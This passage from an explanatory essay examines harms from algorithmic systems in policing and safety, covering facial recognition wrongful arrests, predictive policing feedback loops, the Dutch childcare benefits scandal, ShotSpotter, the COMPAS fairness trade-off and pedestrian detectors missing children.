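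His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, published a report in November 2026 at the Home Office's request. It covers only retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" or that they had to make further enquiries before taking action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account. "Intelligence" here means information that may guide an investigation but doesn't prove anything.

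Other investigators knew the rule but did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they acted inappropriately. The inspectors also found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The software is least reliable on such pictures, and the mask experiments suggest that reviewers also rely on it most in those conditions.

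The inspectors say these failures affect "some" investigators and a "small number" of cases, but that could still mean many people. About 216,000 searches returned at least one possible match in the year to March 2026. If officers relied too heavily on the result in one in a thousand of those searches, about 216 investigations a year would be affected.

Police also did not always log their searches, according to CaraComp, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. This weakens the police's defence, because a force can't know how many unlogged searches led officers to the wrong person. South Wales's claim to have caused no wrongful arrests may be true, but it depends on the force having kept complete records.

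Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that policing "remains committed" to responsible use and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's potential. Pete Fussey was more critical, saying that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny of such systems and that the report gives examples of investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value. The inspectorate's findings support Fussey's point about those cases but don't show that human review usually fails.

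### Trevis Williams

In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. She described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall and about 160 pounds. According to an August 2025 New York Times report, police ran a grainy frame of security footage through facial recognition software, which returned six possible matches. All six were Black men with facial hair and dreadlocks. One was Trevis Williams, whose photograph was on file from an earlier arrest.

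Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed about 230 pounds, eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the woman had described. His phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time, on his way to Brooklyn from his job in Connecticut.

According to the force's own report, the match was not grounds for an arrest. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up, and the woman picked him. Police arrested him in April and held him for more than two days, although he insisted he was not the man in the picture. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

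The police nominally followed the rules. They treated the match as a lead, looked for corroboration and found a witness. But the software had chosen Williams because his face resembled the culprit's, so the witness was likely to see the same resemblance. The police could have caught the mistake without special skills, since his height was available to them and his phone records would have shown that he was the wrong man. In 2026, the city's police inspector general published a report on the force's use of facial recognition.

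A rule requiring evidence other than a face match before a line-up would have helped here. Detroit's police accepted such a rule in 2024, when they settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams (no relation), whom they had wrongly arrested in 2020. The person who picked him out of a line-up had seen the thief only on the security video.

### Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, was looking after children at her home in Tennessee in July 2025 when US marshals arrested her at gunpoint. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, more than a thousand miles away, wanted her for bank fraud. A woman there had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota.

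Facial recognition software had linked the woman on the bank's cameras to Lipps. A Fargo detective then looked at Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures and concluded that her face, build and hair matched, according to the local newspaper, InForum. This human check compared only pictures, and nobody from the Fargo police called Lipps before her arrest.

The Tennessee jail held her without bail as a fugitive because the warrant came from another state. She spent 108 days there before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer then obtained her bank records, which showed that she was making purchases and deposits in Tennessee when the frauds took place. Fargo police first interviewed her on 19 December, more than five months after her arrest, and the case was dismissed on Christmas Eve.

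By then, Lipps had lost her home, her car and her dog because she couldn't pay her bills from jail. She was stranded in Fargo in winter, and local defence lawyers helped pay for her food and hotel room.

The software made the same kind of mistake in both cases, but Williams was in custody for about two days and Lipps for more than five months. Most of that difference came from the warrant, the lack of bail and the transfer between states. A test of the software's accuracy would count each case as one false positive.

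Lipps is White, which shows that a lower error rate for a group doesn't protect every member of it. The harm from a false match also depends on money. Someone with savings and a lawyer could have shown a judge those bank records within days.

### The Kentucky ruling

American courts have started to limit how facial recognition matches can be used. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) describes a case that began on 30 August 2024, when a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a frame from the bank's camera through facial recognition software, which returned two different men. One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska and whose old booking photograph was on file. The other had a Facebook profile.

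Kilmer chose Osorio, and the lawsuit does not explain why. According to the suit, Osorio and the man at the bank had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. The software had returned two people, which should have been a warning, since at least one of them had to be wrong. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

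On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). At this stage, the judge also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

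The judge had to assume that the plaintiff's account was true at this stage of the lawsuit, so no court has yet decided what Kilmer did. Other federal judges don't have to follow the ruling, because it came from a district court. The Florence police already had a policy that a match was only a lead, but it didn't prevent the arrest. The risk of being sued personally might do more to change detectives' behaviour.

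It is harder to define what counts as corroboration. The police in New York had a witness, so Trevis Williams's arrest might well meet a corroboration requirement. The Fargo detective had compared Lipps's face, build and hair with the bank's footage, and a court would have to decide whether that comparison adds anything to the software's match. A rule requiring evidence independent of the person's appearance would cover all three cases.

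### How many wrongful arrests are known

In January 2025, The Washington Post counted eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Seven were Black and one was White. The newspaper found that in most cases police could probably have cleared the person before the arrest with basic work such as checking an alibi.

Trevis Williams, Osorio and Lipps bring the total to 11. Harvey Murphy and Robert Dillon, both White, bring it to at least 13 people, nine of them Black and four White. Murphy was arrested in Texas in 2023 after a retailer's search, according to his lawsuit, and Dillon was arrested in Florida in 2024. This total does not include Alvi Choudhury, who was arrested in Britain.

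Some of these cases show how easily an ordinary check could have exposed the mistake.

| Person | Police force | Time held | Evidence against the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, 2019 | 10 days | He was sending money from a shop 30 miles away |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | 30 hours | He had posted a video from his car at the time |
| Randal Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, 2022 | 6 days | He said he had never been to Louisiana |
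| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | 11 hours | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect was not |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | Over 2 days | He was eight inches too tall |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota, 2025 | Over 5 months | Bank records put her in Tennessee |

The true number is almost certainly higher, because a case becomes public only if the person learns that software picked them out, has good evidence that they were elsewhere, and finds a lawyer or reporter who takes an interest. Police reports often omit the use of the software, and someone who was asleep at home may have no evidence of where they were. Some innocent people plead guilty to get out of jail, and their matches are then recorded as successes. The count also leaves out people whom police question and release.

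Black people account for nine of the 13 known cases, or 69%, compared with about 27% of arrests in the United States. Three things could contribute. Software has tended to produce more false matches for Black people. Police arrest them more often, so more of their photographs are in the databases. Reporters and civil rights lawyers may also be more likely to find and publicise such cases when the person is Black, because they are looking for racial bias. Thirteen cases are too few to tell these causes apart, though the third seems unlikely to explain a gap this large by itself.

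Defenders of facial recognition can fairly ask how these wrongful arrests compare with those made without it. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to roughly seven in ten of the American convictions that the Innocence Project, a legal charity, lists as overturned by DNA evidence. Facial recognition might prevent some wrongful arrests by pointing police to the right person early. Nobody can tell, because police forces don't publish how many of their searches lead to a correct arrest, a wrongful one or none.

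### Does facial recognition widen racial gaps in arrests?

Besides leading to wrongful arrests, facial recognition could widen racial gaps even when its matches are correct, if police use them mostly against one group. Using data from more than a thousand American cities, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared cities whose police used the technology with cities whose police did not, adjusting for other differences between them. Where police used it, arrest rates were higher for Black people and lower for White people.

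The study's design can't show that facial recognition causes racial disparities, though it is often cited as proof. Police forces that choose to buy the technology may also have more officers, more surveillance equipment or a more aggressive approach to street crime, and any of these could widen the gap. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences the researchers could measure. The data also cover whole cities, so they don't show whether facial recognition played any part in a particular arrest.

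The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. New York's police said they found 2,510 possible matches in 2019, when they made roughly 215,000 arrests. Even if every match had led to an arrest, that would be only about 1.2% of the total. Searches on that scale could hardly make a large difference to a city's overall arrest rates, so a large gap would probably reflect something else about the cities that buy the technology.

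The closest thing to a replication is by an overlapping team and had a contrary result. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because cities adopted the technology in different years, the researchers could compare changes in arrests and crime after a city adopted it with changes over the same period in cities that had not yet done so. Rates of violent felonies and homicide fell after adoption, and the racial gap in arrests for violent offences did not widen.

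This design is stronger because anything about a city that stays constant over time can't distort the result. It can still mislead if a city adopted facial recognition at the same time as it made other changes, such as appointing a new police chief or hiring more detectives. It also doesn't show what happens with thefts and minor offences, which account for several of the known wrongful arrests. Where the two studies overlap, the later one deserves more weight.

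The 2024 result is compatible with the cases of Williams, Osorio and Lipps, because even a few hundred wrongful arrests would be too few to detect in the arrest totals of 268 cities. To find them, researchers would need each police force to record every search, the race of the person it returned, what officers did next and how the case ended.

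## How risk scores turn past suspicion into new investigations

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no record of violence and no recent contact with the police. An analysis of arrests and locations had put him on a list of about 400 people whom the police expected to be involved in violent crime. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) opens with this visit.

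A risk score starts with a person or place and leads officials to look for an offence, whereas a face search starts with a crime and leads police to a suspect. Officials can't check everybody, so the score affects who is questioned and whose offences come to light.

A risk ranking can burden one group more than others if its makers train it on records of past enforcement as if these measured offending, or if they include features that stand in for nationality or poverty. The investigations it prompts may also supply the data for the next round of scores, which creates a feedback loop.

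### Enforcement records and actual offending

An evaluation of the Chicago list found that it predicted who would be arrested but not who would be involved in gun violence, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026). Police had allegedly used the list as an informal list of suspects, which would help explain the arrests.

Lum and Isaac measured how much police records can differ from actual offending. They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because a national health survey provides data on drug use that doesn't depend on police records. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, used the 2011 survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square, and compared those estimates with police drug arrests in 2010.

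The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The researchers then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold patrol forecasts to American police forces, on the city's drug records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have directed extra policing at Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. This disparity arose even though the algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and not race.

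The result relies on a national survey, which may not fit Oakland exactly. It also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledges in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). If many buyers travel to a few street markets, drug crime would be more concentrated than drug use, though hardly 200 times more.

Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported PredPol's reply that it does not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a good defence of the company, but PredPol thereby concedes the main point about the data, which is that selective enforcement can skew it. Reports of burglary and car theft come mostly from victims, so they depend less on where officers patrol, though they still depend on whether victims trust the police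 enough to call.

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford) describes police forces that built predictive systems on data from periods of unlawful policing, which can include falsified reports and planted evidence. Records also change when police behaviour does. *After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland's Police Reform Offers New Hope* (Eberhardt, 2026) reports that stops of Black civilians in Oakland fell by 43% after the force adopted new policies and training. A model trained on the earlier stops would rank Black residents as riskier than one trained on the later stops, even if residents' conduct had not changed.

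Newer systems don't need a crime record. According to Laperruque's *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026), the US Border Patrol scans data from number plate cameras and flags drivers whose routes look suspicious so that police can pull them over. The agency also analyses people's financial activity to choose cars to stop, according to a 404 Media story quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page. Because so few drivers are smugglers, most of the people stopped are probably innocent.

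### How a feedback loop works

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as a draw from an urn. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. Any crime in the other neighbourhood goes unrecorded that day.

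Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, area A will usually end up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols, although it should get half. More data doesn't correct the initial skew, because the skew determines where police collect the data.

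Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get 52% of them, but in the urn model it eventually gets all of them. Balls for B are added slightly faster, so the officer goes there more often and finds still more crime there.

This can take a very long time, though. Starting with 100 balls of each colour, the officer would have to record roughly 300,000 more crimes before B received two thirds of the patrols. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 20%, B should get two thirds of the patrols but would have 90% after about 9,000 more recorded crimes.

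Real systems also discard old records, which can speed up the drift. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from pairs of Oakland neighbourhoods by giving each ball in their urn model a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, the model was sending every patrol to the neighbourhood with the most recorded crime. That neighbourhood's fair share was 57% of patrols in one pairing and 61% in another.

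Reports from the public weaken the loop because people call the police regardless of where officers are patrolling. If the crime rates are again 10% and 20%, and reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula puts B's share at 73%, compared with the 67% it should get and the 100% it would get from discoveries alone. The type of crime therefore matters a lot, because victims report most car thefts, whereas police learn of most drug possession by searching people.

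The paper also proposes discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the officer visits each area. If the officer visits A on 90% of days, the force discards 90% of the crimes the officer discovers in A and 10% of those in B. The remaining records are proportional to the true crime rates, and in the simulations this brought the patrols close to their fair shares. A force could do this without changing the software. But the remedy assumes that patrols find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. If officers search Black teenagers more readily than White ones on the same street, discarding records by location will not correct for that.

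Lum and Isaac also simulated a feedback loop. They added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever PredPol's algorithm would have sent patrols, then fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares rose increasingly far above the rate elsewhere.

Both simulations leave out deterrence, the possibility that patrols prevent crime. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) used quirks in how one large American jurisdiction drew its prediction boxes to isolate the effect of the extra policing, and found that it reduced serious property crime. If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled area may produce fewer reports over time, which could weaken or even reverse the loop for serious property crime.

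### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from three Los Angeles police divisions. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers there received daily maps with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm that Lum and Isaac later tested picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst picked them on the other days. The officers did not know which method was used.

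The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when analysts did, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but more crime happened there too. The rate of arrests per crime was similar in two divisions, and in the third it was lower in the algorithm's boxes (8.5%) than in the analysts' (14.9%).

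This is stronger evidence of what officers do with a forecast than a simulation, but it compares the algorithm only with analysts' maps. If analysts already sent too many patrols to Black and Latino areas, an algorithm that did the same would look neutral. The researchers say that they can't tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest.

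The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. It lasted five to eight months in each division, and the algorithm and the analysts probably drew on the same crime records, so any distortion would have affected both. The system used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The researchers say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a force used arrests or discretionary offences instead. As The Markup (2021) points out, the study came from PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result.

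The trial and the Oakland simulation are therefore compatible. The same software may be no more biased than a human analyst when it forecasts car theft from victims' reports, but could badly distort drug enforcement.

Later evidence is mixed. The Markup and Gizmodo obtained more than 7 million real PredPol predictions from 2018 to 2021 and examined 38 cities and counties. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports that they found the software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided White ones. In *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, the journalist Jesse Singal replied that the findings show very little. The skew in predictions shows which residents live with the extra patrols, but it is not enough to show that the predictions are wrong, because burglary victims may also be concentrated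 in those neighbourhoods.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found a different pattern in Baltimore's crime data. When the simulation used all crime records, eight of the ten neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were White. The two other forecasting methods in the study mostly over-policed neighbourhoods that were not White. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the city, the records and the method, so a police force can't assume that a result from Oakland or Los Angeles applies to it.

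The case for using algorithms in policing is that they might let police intrude on fewer people. *Abolition by Algorithm*, a law review article, proposes using them to cut policing and imprisonment as far as possible without increasing crime. It estimates that this could eliminate at least 40% of "Terry stops", in which American police briefly detain someone on suspicion. That would be a large benefit, especially for Black pedestrians, but it depends on police using better predictions to make fewer stops. The Los Angeles officers made more arrests in the boxes with better predictions.

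### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Unlike patrol forecasts, which affect whole neighbourhoods, fraud scores affect specific families. The best-known case comes from the Netherlands, where the state pays working parents part of their childcare costs in advance. In 2013, the tax authority, which administers the benefit, began using a machine-learning model to score applications by their risk of being wrong. Officials then examined those with the highest scores.

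One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents without it could qualify if they lived in the country legally, so nationality was a poor guide to whether a claim was valid. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations. Dutch journalists reported in 2021 that low income also raised the score. Poorer parents receive larger benefits, so checking them may have seemed efficient, but they could also least afford the financial consequences of a mistake.

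Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes what followed a high score. An official reviewed the claim by hand but was not told why the model had picked it. The authority could suspend payments while it asked for contracts, invoices and proof that the parents had paid their share of the costs. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

The demands for repayment caused most of the harm. If parents could not prove part of their contribution, or a signature was missing, officials often reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A family that had received €15,000 and couldn't account for €500 might have to repay all of it. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials denied payment plans to parents they classed, often on little evidence, as having acted with intent or gross negligence. They also seized wages and other benefits.

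Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were wrongly accused between 2005 and 2019. Nearly 70,000 parents later applied to the compensation scheme, and by 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims. Parents lost their jobs, homes and marriages, and some became ill.

Statistics Netherlands counted about 2,000 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care since 2015. Its 2022 comparison found no sign that affected families faced child protection measures more often than similar families, although people often use the count as a measure of the harm the affair caused. The comparison doesn't rule out that debt broke up particular families.

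In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. It promised each victim at least €30,000, cancelled many of their debts and later added payments for their children. Many parents waited years for a decision on larger losses.

The model was responsible for only part of this. It directed scrutiny at foreign and poorer parents and made that scrutiny look objective. But the harsh recoveries began years before the model existed, and officials also found many victims without it, by investigating everyone who used a particular childminding agency. In 2014, for example, a fraud team stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents linked to an agency in Eindhoven, most of whom had a second nationality. It is unclear how many of the victims the model selected.

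The tax authority read the law as requiring all-or-nothing recoveries, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. If the authority had reclaimed only the unproven €500, a wrongly flagged family would have faced some paperwork and perhaps a €500 bill. If it had kept the recovery rules but used no model, fewer foreign parents might have been ruined, but many families still would have been. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which Baumann lists alongside the Dutch case, pursued welfare recipients for debts wrongly calculated by simple income averaging, without machine learning.

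Removing nationality from the model would not have been enough either. A model can still treat foreign parents as riskier because income, family size, address and choice of childminder can all carry some of the same information. To detect this, an agency has to compare how often it wrongly flags Dutch and foreign parents, which means keeping some nationality data for testing.

### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

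A system can also burden one group more than another without scoring people or places. ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones on rooftops and lampposts to detect gunshots. Software estimates where a bang came from and whether it was a shot, a company employee listens to the recording, and police then receive an alert.

Chicago put the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts. According to the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation that campaigned against the system, these districts had the highest proportions of Black and Latino residents. They also had much of the city's gun violence. The city's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of them. On an average day, police received about 88 alerts in the covered districts for which they recorded no such evidence.

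Each alert could bring residents into contact with officers who expected to meet someone with a gun. The inspector general found that some officers also cited the frequency of alerts in an area as a reason to stop or frisk people there. This works like the urn, because a district without sensors produces no alerts and so gives officers no such reason. In March 2021, police responding to an alert chased and fatally shot 13-year-old Adam Toledo. The sensors had detected real shots, and he had been holding a gun moments before he was shot, so an accuracy test would count the alert as a success.

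The company replied that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there was no shot, since people pick up shell casings, revolvers don't eject them, and a bullet may hit nothing. That is fair, and the 9.1% is not an estimate of accuracy. But the company's figure of 97% accuracy has the opposite flaw, because it relied on police forces to report errors, and officers who find nothing on a dark street usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong.

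Supporters also say that residents often don't call the police about gunfire, and that sensors can help get aid to victims nobody has reported. Researchers at the University of Chicago Crime Lab suggested that the system might save dozens of lives a year in this way. In May 2024 the city council voted 34 to 14 to try to keep it. The mayor, Brandon Johnson, had campaigned against it and ended its use that September.

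The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after the sensors arrived, officers took about two minutes longer to reach the most urgent emergency calls in the same districts, probably because they were busy with alerts. The people who lived with the sensors would also have benefited most from a system that worked, so the placement alone doesn't make the system unjust. Whether it was worth having depends on how many victims it saved, weighed against the delays and the stops. The city switched it off without a good estimate of any of these.

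### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

Even a developer with good records and no suspicious features faces a mathematical limit. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for the risk of reoffending. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that made the program, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with one equation:

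**FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)**

Here FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system misses. PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.

The equation follows from counting. The system correctly flags p × (1−FNR) of the group, and for each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1−PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the share of the group that is wrongly flagged by the share that doesn't reoffend, 1−p, gives the FPR.

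Suppose that for two groups of 1,000 people, the system has a precision of 60% and misses 30% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to get one. If the developer cuts A's false positive rate to 20% and still catches 350 reoffenders, only 100 people in A are wrongly flagged. Precision then rises to 78% for A but stays at 60% for B, so an official who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

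In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were the same for both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because the program missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

But in these data, "reoffending" means being arrested again. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A score can then be equally precise across groups in predicting arrests without being equally precise in predicting crimes. The equation holds for any outcome p measures, so it can't show whether that outcome is the right one.

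The kind of equality an agency should prefer depends on what happens to the people it flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain. Reducing one disparity may also create another, as happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for welfare checks.

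The fairness criteria don't have to hold exactly. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose allowing a small difference in false negative rates, which can make predictions more accurate. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) works out how much of one kind of unfairness an agency must accept to reduce another, which is more useful to officials than knowing that perfect fairness is impossible.

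### Does fairness make the public less safe?

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argue that courts usually prevent less violent crime when they equalise error rates across races. For a given number of people in jail, a court prevents the most violent crime by detaining everyone above the same level of risk. Equalising false positive rates usually requires a different threshold for each race, such as detaining White defendants who score above 4 and Black defendants who score above 6. The court then releases some people who are riskier than others it detains.

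The researchers tested a single risk threshold on the same Florida county data that ProPublica used. It would have detained about 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Equalising the false positive rates between the two groups would have raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. The researchers also consider a single threshold fair in itself, because it holds everyone to the same standard.

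Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that such estimates overstate how many reoffenders a fairer model would miss, because they count a new arrest as a new crime. By one estimate they cite, Black people make up 12.5% of Americans who use illegal drugs but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. Some of the "reoffenders" whom a fairer model misses may therefore have done nothing that would have got a White person arrested. They add that several models are often about equally accurate, so a developer can choose the least discriminatory one with little loss of accuracy.

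They also tested a fairness constraint on the COMPAS data, requiring the model to rate Black people and others as high risk at the same rate. The number of Black people it wrongly flagged fell from 63 to 2, and the number of others from 27 to 1. But the number of people it rated low risk who were later rearrested rose from 107 to 250 among Black people and from 124 to 171 among others.

These results support the argument less strongly than the authors suggest. The constrained model wrongly flagged almost nobody in any group, as one would expect if it simply flagged far fewer people. A court could achieve much the same result by raising the threshold for everyone. The model also missed 190 more people who were later rearrested. For this drawback to disappear, nearly all of those arrests would have to reflect biased policing, and the authors accept that there are no reliable data on who actually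 commits crimes.

The objection about arrest data is also strongest for drug offences, where police have the most discretion, but the 7% estimate is for violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that arrests for violence are skewed too. They cite research that adjusts for economic conditions, neighbourhood crime and policing, and say it does not support the idea that Black people commit more violent crime than White people. If the skew is moderate, equal error rates would increase violent crime by between zero and 7%, and the victims of the additional crimes would often live in the same neighbourhoods as the people released.

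Some of the conflict goes away if a flag leads to something less harmful. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues for looking beyond the formal criteria, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention supervision or social services as alternatives to jail. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. In those courts a high score brings a benefit, and the people with the most reason to complain are those the system misses.

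## When a safety system protects some groups less than others

People rarely find out when a safety system misses them. A false positive such as a wrongful arrest leaves a police record and a person with a grievance. But when a car's software doesn't recognise a child in the road, the police record a collision. When a filter lets a scam through, the victim reports a fraud, if they report anything. An identity check that accepts a spoofed face raises no alert. If these false negatives fall mostly on one group, its members get less protection while the system's logs look normal.

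Official statistics also make the harm harder to see. According to Streetsblog USA's *Three Unseen Harms of America's Pedestrian Death Crisis* (2024), American hospitals may not record that an injured patient was a pedestrian, and road death totals don't always include pedestrians who die of their injuries later. Crash data can omit what the car did. WardsAuto reports that researchers who analysed 21.1 million American crashes have not yet determined whether the automatic brakes activated.

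Researchers therefore have to look for false negatives. They can run the software on pictures in which someone has already marked every person, drive cars toward dummies, read a random sample of what a filter let through, or compare accident rates with and without the system.

### Children and pedestrian detectors

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. They tested eight pedestrian detectors, programs that draw a box around each person in a camera image, on 8,311 street images from four public collections. Two people labelled the pedestrians by age and gender, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, which left out the hardest cases. A pedestrian counted as missed if the detector drew no box that overlapped the correct one by more than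 half.

The preprint and the final version, *Bias behind the Wheel*, agree about children. These are the final miss rates, which are the same thing as false negative rates:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Average by day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Average at night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN, the best for adults | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| PRNet, the worst for both | 44.7% | 61.3% |

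All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. Even the detector that was best at finding adults was about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. This is probably partly because children take up fewer pixels. The gap barely changed when the researchers cut the adult sample to a fifth of its size, so it isn't caused by having few children in the test. This check doesn't show whether training on more pictures of children would help. The night-time rate for children is the least certain, because the percentages imply a sample of only about 70.

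The preprint reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. In the final version, the average miss rates are 29.7% for dark-skinned and 30.2% for light-skinned people, and the difference is not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by a statistically significant 2.2 to 3.9 points.

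King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* still gives the older figure of 7.5% for the skin-tone gap in detection, and attributes it to training pictures that show more light-skinned people. The researchers have since replaced that finding. The new result doesn't settle the question, though, because all the skin-tone labels come from one collection with only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians.

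*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined posture instead of age. It used a much larger sample of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, and included versions of YOLOv12, a more recent detector. Detectors tended to miss people who stood with their legs together and people seen from the side, which is how a car usually sees someone crossing the road. Hidden legs affected detection more than a hidden head. One detector, ALFNet, missed people with a hidden ankle about 30 percentage points more often at the stricter thresholds. Parked cars hide the lower part of the body, which means they hide more of a child than of an adult.

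The threshold matters as much here as in face matching. When the researchers raised the required confidence score from 0 to 0.75, ALFNet's miss rate rose from 7% to 61% and Cascade R-CNN's from 1% to 11%. But a low threshold can make a car brake for shadows, which may cause a rear-end crash.

### From a missed detection to a collision

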